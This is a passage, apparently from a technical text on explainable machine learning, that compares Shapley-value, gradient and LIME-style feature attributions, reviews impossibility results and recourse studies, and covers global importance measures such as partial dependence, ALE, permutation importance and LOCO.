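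In the conditional column, x3 is as informative as x1 because each determines the other. Whichever of the two is added first gets all the credit they share. Averaged over the six possible orders, the scores are about (0.58, 0.83, 0.58). They still add up to 2, but x3, which the model never uses, now has the same score as x1, which the model depends on. The score for x2 has also risen slightly, although x2 is independent of x3.

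The marginal scores also depend on a choice of comparison that they don't show. With a single baseline of (0, 0, 0), the scores are (2, 1, 0). With (0, 1, 0) they are (3, 0, 0), with (1, 0, 0) they are (0, 2, 0), and with (1, 1, 0) they are all zero. Their average is again (1.25, 0.75, 0). A marginal Shapley value is always an average of single-baseline scores, so it changes with the people in the comparison group. The scores for late payments and card balances changed in this way for Sudjianto and Burakov's refused applicant.

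### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues recommend marginal Shapley values for the refused loan applicant in their example and conditional values for the cancer biologist. They tested the first recommendation with a logistic regression that predicts defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional values, then replaced as many as ten features, one at a time in that order, with their averages across all applicants. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

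Marginal values were almost certain to do well on this test. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is β(x − μ), its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the output falls when the feature moves to its mean. The experiment confirms that marginal values follow the model's arithmetic, which is the argument in their favour. It is not evidence that applicants could act on them, because paying off a credit card changes several features at once.

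For the biologist's case, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values at every position in the ranking. An elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, already divides credit among them, so a biologist could also switch to this model and keep the marginal values.

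The main objection to conditional values is that they credit features the model doesn't use, as with the 0.58 for x3. When Chen and colleagues fitted a model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, body mass index received credit even though they had left it out of the model. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes that the conditional approach equates correlation with causation and that nobody should use it when features are correlated. This seems too strong, because learning that x3 is 1 does raise the expected output from 1 to 2, and the score correctly reflects this. The error is to conclude from the score that the model uses x3. Crediting unused features can even be useful. If a lender has removed race from its model, the marginal score for race is zero by construction, but a conditional score may reveal that other features stand in for it. Chen and colleagues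 note that ordinary correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

Marginal values have the opposite weakness because, like LIME, they depend on inputs that never occur. Suppose a second model adds the term 10(x1 − x3) to f. Since x3 always equals x1, the term is zero and the two models give every real person the same prediction. The marginal scores still change from (1.25, 0.75, 0) to (6.25, 0.75, −5), because the averages include people with x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, who do not exist. The conditional scores stay the same. In defence of marginal values, *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) suggests that users and regulators may want to know how a model behaves on hypothetical cases, including unrealistic ones. The example supports this. If x3 stops matching x1, perhaps because a supplier changes a data field, only the second model will go badly wrong.

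The same work describes another option for people who want causal answers about the world. They can fill in the unknown features according to how those features would respond if someone changed the known ones. This requires knowing, at least partly, which features cause which. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues had already objected in 2020 that repairs to Shapley-based importance add further complexity of this kind. It is hard to fault Shapley values in particular for this, though, because any method would need causal knowledge to answer a causal question.

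### Irrelevant features with high scores

Joao Marques-Silva and his collaborators have argued since 2023 that SHAP scores mislead even when all features are independent, in which case marginal and conditional values are equal. In their logic-based approach, a set of features is *sufficient* if holding them fixed guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

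*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example of a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The tree returns 1 when x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and returns 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0) it returns 0. Holding x2, x3 and x4 at 0 guarantees that result whatever the value of x1, and no other minimal set of features guarantees it, so x1 is irrelevant. But x1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, larger in magnitude than the −0.120 of each relevant feature.

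They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of these functions, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in absolute value, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature scores highest. A function counts toward these figures if the problem arises for any of its 16 inputs. Based on the paper's counts, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one for 10% of all inputs and scores highest for 0.16%. Trained models are not randomly chosen truth tables, so we can infer little from these rates about credit models, but the problem is not confined to one contrived tree.

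The published version, *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives a more striking example. A college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the rest, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for other arts students, and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, honours status alone determines the prediction, yet its SHAP score is exactly 0, while the field of study scores −0.5 and the urban household 0.08.

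The value is zero because the changes from learning honours status cancel when averaged over all orders. Learning it first lowers the expected number from 1.42 to 1, but learning it after the field of study raises the number from 0.5 to 1. If the model predicted 3 and 2 for the arts students instead of 7 and 4, honours status would rank first. So the explanation for an honours student in the sciences depends on predictions for arts students outside the honours programme.

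These calculations are correct, but whether they refute SHAP depends on what question the scores are meant to answer. SHAP scores divide the gap between a prediction and the average. In the four-feature example, x1 affects that gap because the output is never 1 when x1 = 1, so learning that x1 is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The score is positive because x1 = 0 pushes the output towards 1, although the other features outweigh it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject any appeal to the sign because x1 has no part in producing this 0 or in changing it. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) also prove that the smallest change that alters a prediction never involves an irrelevant feature. That is a strong reason not to use SHAP scores to decide what to change or what guarantees a decision, though it does not make them wrong as a division of the gap.

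The critics have since moved closer to this view. In 2023 they called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) keep the Shapley formula and attribute the problem to the value function. Their value function sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise, so a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores for the honours student are (1, 0, 0). In the four-feature example, x1 scores 0 and the other features score 1/3 each. However, these scores give less detail. For f = x1 + 2·x1·x2 at (1, 1, 1), they are (0.5, 0.5, 0), which doesn't show that x1 contributes more on average or how far the prediction is from the typical one.

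Létoffé and colleagues also compared their tool's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top few features. Agreement averaged 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which fits the larger datasets better than the smaller ones. The result shows that the two value functions measure different things, but not which one a user needs. The researchers quote one defence of SHAP that appeals to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and tens of thousands of citations. They rightly reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, but a user who wants the gap divided has a better defence.

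### Computing the scores

The Shapley formula uses v for every group of features, and n features form 2ⁿ groups. With 30 features, there are about a billion groups, and computing v for each may take many runs of the model because v is an average.

Decision trees allow an exact shortcut for marginal values. A sum of trees is a sum of leaves, each of which contributes its value to the inputs that reach it, so by linearity we can compute the scores for each leaf separately and add them. For one leaf and one baseline applicant, let a be the number of features on which only the explained applicant passes the tests along the path, and b the number on which only the baseline applicant does. If both fail on some feature, the leaf contributes nothing. Otherwise, a mixture of the two applicants reaches the leaf only if it takes all of the a features from the explained applicant and all of the b features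 from the baseline. Counting the orders of arrival shows that each of the a features gains the leaf's value times (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!, and each of the b features loses the leaf's value times a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!.

The function x1 + 2·x1·x2 can be written as a tree with three leaves, worth 3 at (1, 1), 1 at (1, 0), and 0 whenever x1 is 0. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the leaf worth 3 adds 1.5 to each feature's share. The leaf worth 1 adds 0.5 to x1's share and subtracts 0.5 from x2's. The totals are 2 and 1, as before. A model with 100 trees of depth 4 has at most 1,600 leaves, so this takes far less computation than going through a billion groups.

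Conditional values are harder to calculate because the analyst has to estimate how every group of features predicts the others. Even for a linear model, Chen and colleagues had to assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution to calculate these values.

For models without such structure, Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which treats the scores as coefficients of a regression. It fits an additive model to the game, predicting v(S) − v(∅) by the sum of the scores of the features in S. The Shapley values are exactly the scores that minimize the squared errors when a group of size s has weight

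w(s) = 1 / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of groups of that size, and the scores must add up to v(all) − v(∅). In the running example without x3, the groups {x1} and {x2} have equal weight and raise the average by 1 and 0.5. The scores must total 2, which leaves 0.5 to spare, and least squares splits it equally to give 1.25 and 0.75.

This is LIME with different weights and a constraint on the total. The regression can use a sample of groups instead of all of them, and each sampled group helps to estimate every feature's score. KernelSHAP draws groups in proportion to w, which favours very small and very large groups. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) points out that this choice is a heuristic. The recommendation from regression theory is to sample by *leverage*, a measure of how much a single row of data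 can influence the fit. The paper proves that a group of size s has leverage 1/C(n, s). Its method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, picks a random group of that size, and corrects the weights for this sampling.

On eight datasets where the tree shortcut supplied the true values, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimized KernelSHAP in the standard software. On the Adult income data, with ten evaluations of v per feature, Leverage SHAP's squared error averaged 0.4% of the sum of the squared true scores, compared with 1.0% for optimized KernelSHAP and 6.0% for the plain version. Much of the improvement over the plain version comes from sampling each group together with its complement, which optimized KernelSHAP also does. In Musco and Witter's tests, this pairing alone cut the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more.

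Their theorem covers a number of evaluations proportional to n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated scores then fit the regression almost as well as the true Shapley values do, with a squared error at most 1 + ε times as large. A corollary turns this into a bound on the scores themselves:

sum of squared errors in the scores ≤ ε · γ · sum of squared true scores.

The factor γ measures how badly an additive model fits the game. It is zero if features never interact, and it can be large if they interact strongly or if all the scores are nearly equal. Analysts do not know γ in advance, and the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so they cannot use it to confirm that 5,000 evaluations are enough, although they can use Hoeffding's inequality to confirm that 738 applicants are enough.

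The bound also applies only to the total squared error across all features. Suppose ε·γ is 0.01, one feature has a true score of 10, and the other scores are small. The squared errors may then add up to about 1, so a feature with a true score of 0.5 could come out at −0.4. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee the signs or ranking of the minor features. The theorem also doesn't help with choosing v, which Musco and Witter take as given. Different choices of v may explain why Marques-Silva and Huang report little or no correlation between SHAP's output and exact Shapley values, while Musco and Witter find errors of around 1%. Marques-Silva and Huang's exact scores average over all possible inputs equally, whereas SHAP draws its comparisons from data, so the two studies were probably measuring error against different exact scores.

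### Gradients and integrated gradients

For a neural network, the *gradient* of f at x provides scores with less computation. It lists the slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measure how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them, even for an image with a million pixels. Colouring each pixel by the size of its slope produces a saliency map. Researchers have since tested saliency maps on networks with randomized weights.

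A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a model adds 10 risk points for each late payment up to a maximum of 30, so that f = 10 · min(x, 3), and an applicant has five late payments. One late payment more or less would not change the score, so the gradient is 0. But the late payments account for all 30 points. The function has *saturated* at x = 5, and the gradient there does not reflect the rise between x = 0 and x = 3.

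*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, collects the slopes along the whole way from a baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt.

The integral is the average slope for feature i as all features move together in a straight line from b to x. From a baseline of no late payments, the slope is 10 for the first three-fifths of the way and 0 after that, so the average is 6 and the score is 5 × 6 = 30. In practice the software averages the gradient at at least a few dozen points along the line. It can check the result because the exact scores must add up to f(x) − f(b).

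The same applicant's score is 10 with a baseline of two late payments and 0 with a baseline of three. All three answers are correct for their respective baselines. Choosing a baseline is harder for images because no picture is obviously neutral. A black image is a common baseline, but it makes xᵢ − bᵢ zero for every black pixel, so the pixels of a black cat receive no attribution, however much the network relies on the cat's outline to recognize it.

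Integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline often agree. For x1 + 2·x1·x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), both give x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 1. They differ on x1·x2², where the Shapley value credits each feature with half of the output, while integrated gradients gives x1 a third and x2 two thirds. The Shapley value switches each feature from 0 to 1 in a single step, so squaring x2 does not affect the result. Integrated gradients also needs a function without jumps. The output of a decision tree is flat between its thresholds, so the slopes are zero and every feature gets a score of zero, even when the output changes.

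### Completeness and linearity

Despite these differences, the two methods share two properties. The first is *completeness*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and its reference level. This difference is f(x) − f(b) for integrated gradients and single-baseline Shapley values, and f(x) minus the average prediction for marginal and conditional Shapley values. Completeness follows from the efficiency axiom for Shapley values and from the fundamental theorem of calculus for integrated gradients, since adding up slopes along a path gives the total change. LIME's scores lack this property, as its missed anchors showed.

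*Linearity* means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, f = αg + βh, then each feature's score for f is α times its score for g plus β times its score for h, provided the input and the reference stay the same. This holds because averages, differences and integrals all preserve weighted sums. Linearity makes the shortcut for trees possible. It does not extend to other transformations, which matters for credit models that add log odds. A score of 1 on the log-odds scale raises a 50% probability of default to 73%, but a 1% probability only to 2.7%, so nobody can convert such scores into percentage points one feature at a time.

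The sufficiency scores of Létoffé and colleagues are neither complete nor linear. They add up to 1 whatever the prediction, and doubling the model's output doesn't change them. For methods that are both complete and linear, an impossibility theorem limits what a reader can infer from a score about the model's behaviour.

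## What feature attributions cannot tell their reader

A positive score from a complete attribution method does not tell the reader whether increasing the feature would increase the output. Consider two models with a single feature, f(x) = min(x, 3 − x) and g(x) = x/2. Both return 1 at x = 2 and 0 at a baseline of x = 0. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output at x = 2 and the output at the baseline. With only one feature, every complete method therefore gives x a score of +1 in both models. But raising x slightly above 2 lowers f and raises g.

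In both cases, the score correctly gives the feature's share of the gap between the prediction and the baseline. But the reader has used it to answer a different question, about how the model behaves on inputs close to x. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that when a model could be any of a broad class of functions, no rule for reading such scores reliably answers questions of this kind.

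### Why the scores need not beat guessing

Bilodeau's group treats the reader's question as a hypothesis test about how a model's output changes as one feature of an input moves through a range around its present value. The null hypothesis is that the output follows one pattern, such as rising, and the alternative is that it follows another, such as falling. The reader sees only the attribution and applies a rule to it, which may be random, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule's *specificity* is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

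Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability 0.3 has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and every guess of this sort gives a total of 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, any rule and any two patterns,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

This result needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range in question. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that follow either pattern inside the range and are made of straight pieces outside it. Large enough neural networks with ReLU units (which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero) meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and for them the score and the baseline together determine the slope.

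The proof works by changing the model away from the point. Let the range run from 1.5 to 2.5, where f falls by one for each unit of x. Below 1.5, we replace f with a straight line of slope s that joins it at 1.5. The output at the baseline is now 1.5 − 1.5s, so the score is 1.5s − 0.5. This is the original +1 when s = 1, 0 when s = 1/3, and 10 when s = 7, although f is unchanged between 1.5 and 2.5. The same change works on g, so any score is compatible with any pattern, and a rising model and a falling model can have the same score. If the rule rejects at that score with probability q, its specificity is at most 1 − q and its sensitivity is at most q. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because each feature in a sum of one-feature functions has the same score as it would under its own function alone.

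This covers integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but have not proved one.

The gradient does distinguish f from g at x = 2, where the slopes are −1 and 1/2. The paper presents this as an advantage of gradients and includes a proposition that gradients always reveal whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough range. The proposition is false as stated because it assumes one range for all differentiable models. How small the range must be depends on the model, since a function can be flat at x and have a steep bump right beside it.

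A worst-case theorem does not show how often a reader would go wrong, so the paper considers simple models such as ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average m, which lies between 1/2 and 1. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a exceeds 1/2. The score is a(1 − m) − 1, which is positive only when a exceeds 1/(1 − m), a number above 2. The sign of the score therefore gives the wrong direction for 29% to 31% of models, depending on m, which is little better than the 31% error rate of a reader who always answers "the output falls".

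### Recourse and spurious features

The theorem applies to two practical questions. The first concerns *recourse*, a way for people to change a decision about them. In its simplest form, the question is whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output on average. The second is whether the model depends on a feature that should not affect its output, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

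A score of zero is especially easy to misread, because a feature with that score can still affect the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The version of f with s = 1/3 also has a score of zero, although its output changes by one unit for each unit of x. The theorem does not strictly cover features with only two values, such as whether a trial applies a given rule. But in Marques-Silva and Huang's example, the student's honours status had a score of exactly 0 even though it determined the prediction by itself.

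High scores can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world rather than the model. Suppose one instrument measures a signal plus background noise and another measures only the noise. The best model for predicting the signal subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second reading gets a non-zero score even though it is unrelated to the signal. That score is correct about the model, which does use the second reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to such variables.

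Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables (including credit approvals and the ages of abalone) and three of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 inputs per network. They found the right answers by moving one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recording the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing on both questions in almost every case. On the tables, gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing, though each feature there was a single pixel, which rarely matters much alone.

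The recourse experiment used a crude rule that predicted raising a feature would help if its score was above a cutoff. In a linear model, the score is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its baseline, so a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative score when it is below its baseline. If the baseline is the average input, the score has the wrong sign for every below-average feature, even though a reader could recover the coefficient exactly by dividing the score by that difference. This may be why integrated gradients did better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum. The experiment is good evidence against reading a positive score as "more of this would help", but weaker evidence about what a careful reader could learn from the scores.

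### Querying the model instead

Anyone who can run the model can answer questions about nearby inputs by computing the outputs there, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. For the simple version of recourse, this requires no assumptions about the model. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 random values of a feature above its current value and 738 below it are enough to estimate the average output on each side to within 0.05, with 95% confidence for each average.

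Sensitivity is harder to rule out because queries can miss a narrow spike in the output. The analyst needs a limit L on how fast the output can change. Then, if the output rises by ε at some point, it is still raised at every point closer than ε/L, and enough random queries will hit that region. In the paper's example, ten features, perhaps the pixels of a watermark, can each increase by up to 0.05, L is 1, and the analyst is looking for a rise of 0.01. The paper estimates that roughly 20,000 random queries detect such a rise with over 90% probability.

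That is too optimistic. The paper's formula gives about 88% for 20,000 queries, and it assumes that the peak is well inside the region. If the peak is in a corner, the raised region is 1,024 times smaller, and more than 22 million random queries are needed for a 90% chance of finding it. An evenly spaced grid needs far fewer. With three values per feature, every point is within 0.0084 of a query, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries are certain to detect the rise. A single feature would need only three queries, but the paper also proves that the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, whatever the method of querying.

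*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) uses queries to a model to show loan applicants what they could change to get approved. A feature's *responsiveness score* is the share of feasible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. An applicant cannot become younger, for example, and a longer account history must come with a higher age. When there are too many feasible changes to list, the method tries 500 at random. If none leads to approval, the analyst can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of the feasible changes would.

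They compared these scores with the usual practice of telling refused applicants the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. For a logistic regression on home-equity credit data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that could reverse the refusal if changed alone. For many applicants no such feature existed, because 22.2% had no route to approval and another 36.8% had to change at least two features. Among the 41.0% who could gain approval by changing one feature, the SHAP list contained such a feature for about 55% and the LIME list for 18%.

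The impossibility theorem does not explain these failures, because a logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale. A reader who knew every slope exactly would still need to know which features the applicant can change and whether any feasible change is large enough. Excluding features that nobody can change raised the share of SHAP lists with a helpful feature only from 22.7% to 29.7%.

### Which explanations are informative

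The impossibility theorem covers only complete and linear scores. The November 2026 version of *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* also considers other kinds of explanation. It defines an explanation as *informative* if it narrows down f beyond what the prediction at x₀ already shows. More precisely, if some further inputs are drawn at random, there must be a positive probability that the explanation excludes some combination of outputs on those inputs that the prediction alone allows.

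An explanation can exclude some functions without giving the reader any information about inputs other than the one explained. A decision tree, for example, has a gradient of zero at almost every input. Learning that the gradient is zero at x₀ excludes trees with a split exactly there, but moving such a split slightly produces a tree that is still allowed and gives the same outputs on the sample.

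An *anchor* is a rule that the input being explained satisfies, together with the share of all inputs satisfying the rule for which the model gives the same decision. A *counterfactual* is another input for which the model gives a different decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if f could be | Informative if f must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with limited slopes | a function with limited slopes and limited curvature |
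| SHAP (marginal) | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

The proofs of the negative results share an idea with the impossibility theorem. They take a function that disagrees with f elsewhere and alter it on a tiny part of the space, so that it receives the same explanation as f but keeps its values on the sample. For gradients, it is enough to bend the function in a small region around x₀. SHAP scores depend only on the function's average output and its values at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep tree can fit any finite sample with leaves small enough to avoid all those inputs, so the rest of the tree can be chosen to produce the required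 scores.

For sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly but is still uninformative. A reader who knows how much an income of 40,000 contributes can infer nothing about an income of 40,001 if the function can jump anywhere.

Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals remain informative for all the rich classes on which the paper tests them. An anchor without exceptions guarantees the decision throughout a region. The nearest counterfactual does too, because every input closer to x₀ must receive the same decision as x₀. But most counterfactual software uses a heuristic search, so it cannot guarantee that no nearer counterfactual exists.

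Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. These results use a strict standard that counts only what the reader can rule out with certainty. By that standard, someone who sees a bank's decisions on 738 applicants learns nothing about the next applicant if f could be any tree, but can still estimate the approval rate to within 5 points. The paper leaves arguments that hold only with high probability to future work.

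### When a gradient settles the decision

With a limit on curvature, a gradient can prove something useful. Suppose the output runs from −1 to 1 and the lender approves when it is positive. At x₀ the output is 0.4 and the gradient has length 0.1. The reader also knows that the curvature is at most 0.1, meaning that the gradient changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. At a distance r from x₀, the output is then at least

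0.4 − 0.1r − (0.1/2)r².

The second term is the most that the output can fall along the initial slope, and the third is the most that it can fall further because the slope gets steeper. At r = 1 the bound is 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.25, so every applicant within distance 1 gets the same decision. The bound reaches zero at r = 2, so the same holds at any distance below 2. Without the gradient, the reader could not exclude a slope of 0.3 at x₀, and with that slope the output could reach zero at a distance of about 1.1.

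A limit on curvature is hard to get. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the output of a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and its gradient jumps from one piece to the next. No finite limit on curvature holds across such a jump. The lender could instead report the gradient with a radius within which the gradient changes slowly and a limit on how fast it changes there. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that this addition makes gradients informative for all continuously differentiable functions with limited slopes. But the gradient at x₀ does not supply the radius or the limit, so somebody has to establish them separately.

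### Are trained models as bad as the worst case?

One objection is that explanations may work well on trained models, which form a much smaller class than all piecewise linear functions. For example, nobody trains a network to have a steep bump beside every applicant.

*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) found that SHAP and LIME matched the model when the relationship was linear, even with a spurious feature in the data. *GradCFA* (2026) reports that on three tabular datasets, the feature SHAP ranked as most important also mattered most for generating counterfactuals. This second result suggests that SHAP can identify a dominant feature, but it is not evidence that SHAP shows an individual which way to change that feature.

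Trained models can also behave badly in ways that a signed score cannot express. Cheon and colleagues trained boosted trees on another credit dataset and found a refused applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 for whom changing income alone would lead to approval only if it fell by at least 581. Another applicant was using 99% of the available credit. Reducing this to 66% would have led to approval, but reducing it to 55% would not.

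Agreement between attribution methods does not show that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored internal features of a trained network, then intervened on those features to measure their effects. In one part of the network, scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly with the measured effects. The test covered one model, one layer and one task.

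As the objection says, the theorems do not show how often explanations of trained models fail. But a reader who relies on the objection assumes that this particular model is well behaved. The explanation cannot provide evidence for that assumption, so the reader needs other evidence, such as a depth limit or a set of queries.

### Explanations as an aid to debugging

A second objection is that explanations can be useful without any guarantee. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* accepts this for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional false lead does little harm. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, make a similar case for medicine. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would respond to changes in the input. This is compatible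 with the impossibility theorem, because a method that fails in the worst case can still help with the models people encounter in practice.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attributions can reveal that a network relies on a spurious signal. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding an artificial signal to one class, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Attributions could confirm that a network relied on a tag or stripes if the analyst already suspected this and applied them to an image that contained the signal. Attributions worked less well for the blur. When the analyst had only images without the signal, attributions did not conclusively separate the faulty networks from the normal ones. They also sometimes highlighted a signal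 that the network did not rely on.

The same researchers asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed model was fit for use. Participants who had not heard about the possible signals did not detect the problem, whichever explanation they saw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some methods may reveal unknown signals. It also proposes a way to compare methods on this task.

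Even a correct highlight may not show which property of the highlighted region the model used. *Signal or noise?* gives the example of a network that reads heart traces. If the map highlights the T-wave, one of the bumps in the trace of each heartbeat, the network could be using the wave's height, shape or timing.

Attributions are therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. An analyst who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can check more directly by adding the tag to images from other classes and counting how often the network switches to the class associated with it. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of check to establish which of their networks were faulty. They classed a network as faulty if it switched for more than 85% of the images, and as normal if it switched for fewer than 10%.

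## Measuring how much a feature matters overall

A lender deciding whether to keep paying for a data field wants to know how much the field matters across all applicants. It may matter to the lender's present model, or to predicting default as well as possible. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) calls the second *intrinsic* importance and defines it as the predictive performance that the best possible predictor loses when the feature is unavailable. The two are separate estimands and can differ completely. If the lender's model never uses the age of the credit file, its reliance on file age is zero, but a better model might gain a lot from it, so the decision about paying for the field depends on intrinsic importance.

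### Curves of a feature's average effect

Write applicant i's record as (uᵢ, wᵢ), where uᵢ is the feature of interest and wᵢ is everything else. *Partial dependence* at a value t, such as an income of 40,000, is the average output after the analyst gives every applicant that value and leaves the rest of each record alone:

PD(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(t, wᵢ).

Plotting this for many values of t gives a curve. The method takes little computation and works for any model, but its calculations include applicants who could not exist.

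*Accumulated local effects* (ALE), which Apley and Zhu proposed in 2020, stay closer to the data. The analyst cuts the feature's range into intervals with edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For the nₖ applicants whose real value lies in interval k, the analyst moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge and averages the change in output. The curve at t adds up these averages for every interval up to the one that contains t:

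ALE(t) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, wᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, wᵢ)].

The two curves can look very different. Suppose f = x1·x2, and both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The partial dependence of x1 is flat at zero, because for any value of x1 the positive and negative values of x2 cancel. Partial dependence gives as much weight to x1 = 2 with x2 = −2 as to x1 = 2 with x2 = 2, although the first combination almost never occurs. If the features are normally distributed, people with x1 = 2 have an x2 of 1.8 on average, so their average output is 3.6. The ALE curve for x1 rises by 1.8 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2, and the curve for x2 accounts for the other half.

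ALE doesn't remove all impossible cases. If a third feature always equals x1, even a small step in x1 alone produces an applicant who cannot exist. Narrow intervals keep the steps small, but they contain few applicants, which makes the averages noisy.

Neither curve uses the true outcomes, so neither shows how much of the model's accuracy depends on the feature.

### Shuffling a feature or leaving it out

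Leo Breiman introduced *permutation importance* in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant gets another applicant's value uᵢ′, and measures how much the model's loss L (such as its squared error) increases:

PI = (1/n) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(uᵢ′, wᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(uᵢ, wᵢ))].

*Leave-one-covariate-out* importance, or LOCO, requires a second model g, which the analyst trains in the same way but without the feature. LOCO is the difference between the two models' expected losses on new cases:

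LOCO = E[L(y, g(w))] − E[L(y, f(u, w))].

A linear example shows how much the two measures can differ. Let y = x1 + x2 + noise, where x1 and x2 each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. The model has learned this relation exactly, and the loss is squared error.

Shuffling x1 replaces it with x1′, the value from another case chosen at random, so the prediction changes by x1 − x1′. This is the difference between two independent values with variance 1, so its average square is 1 + 1 = 2. The permutation importance is therefore 2 at any correlation.

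If the analyst drops x1 and retrains the model, x2 can partly replace it. The best linear prediction of x1 from x2 is r·x2, so the new model gives x2 a coefficient of 1 + r. The rest of x1 has variance 1 − r², which is the LOCO importance. It is 1 when the features are uncorrelated but only 0.19 when r = 0.9. Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove both results for linear models with any number of features in *Please Stop Permuting Features*.

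The present model's error would rise by 2 if x1 suddenly became useless, perhaps because a data supplier mixed up its records. It would rise by 0.19 if a lender cancelled its subscription to x1 and retrained the model without it. A lender that used the first number to decide whether to keep the subscription would overestimate the increase in error by a factor of more than ten.

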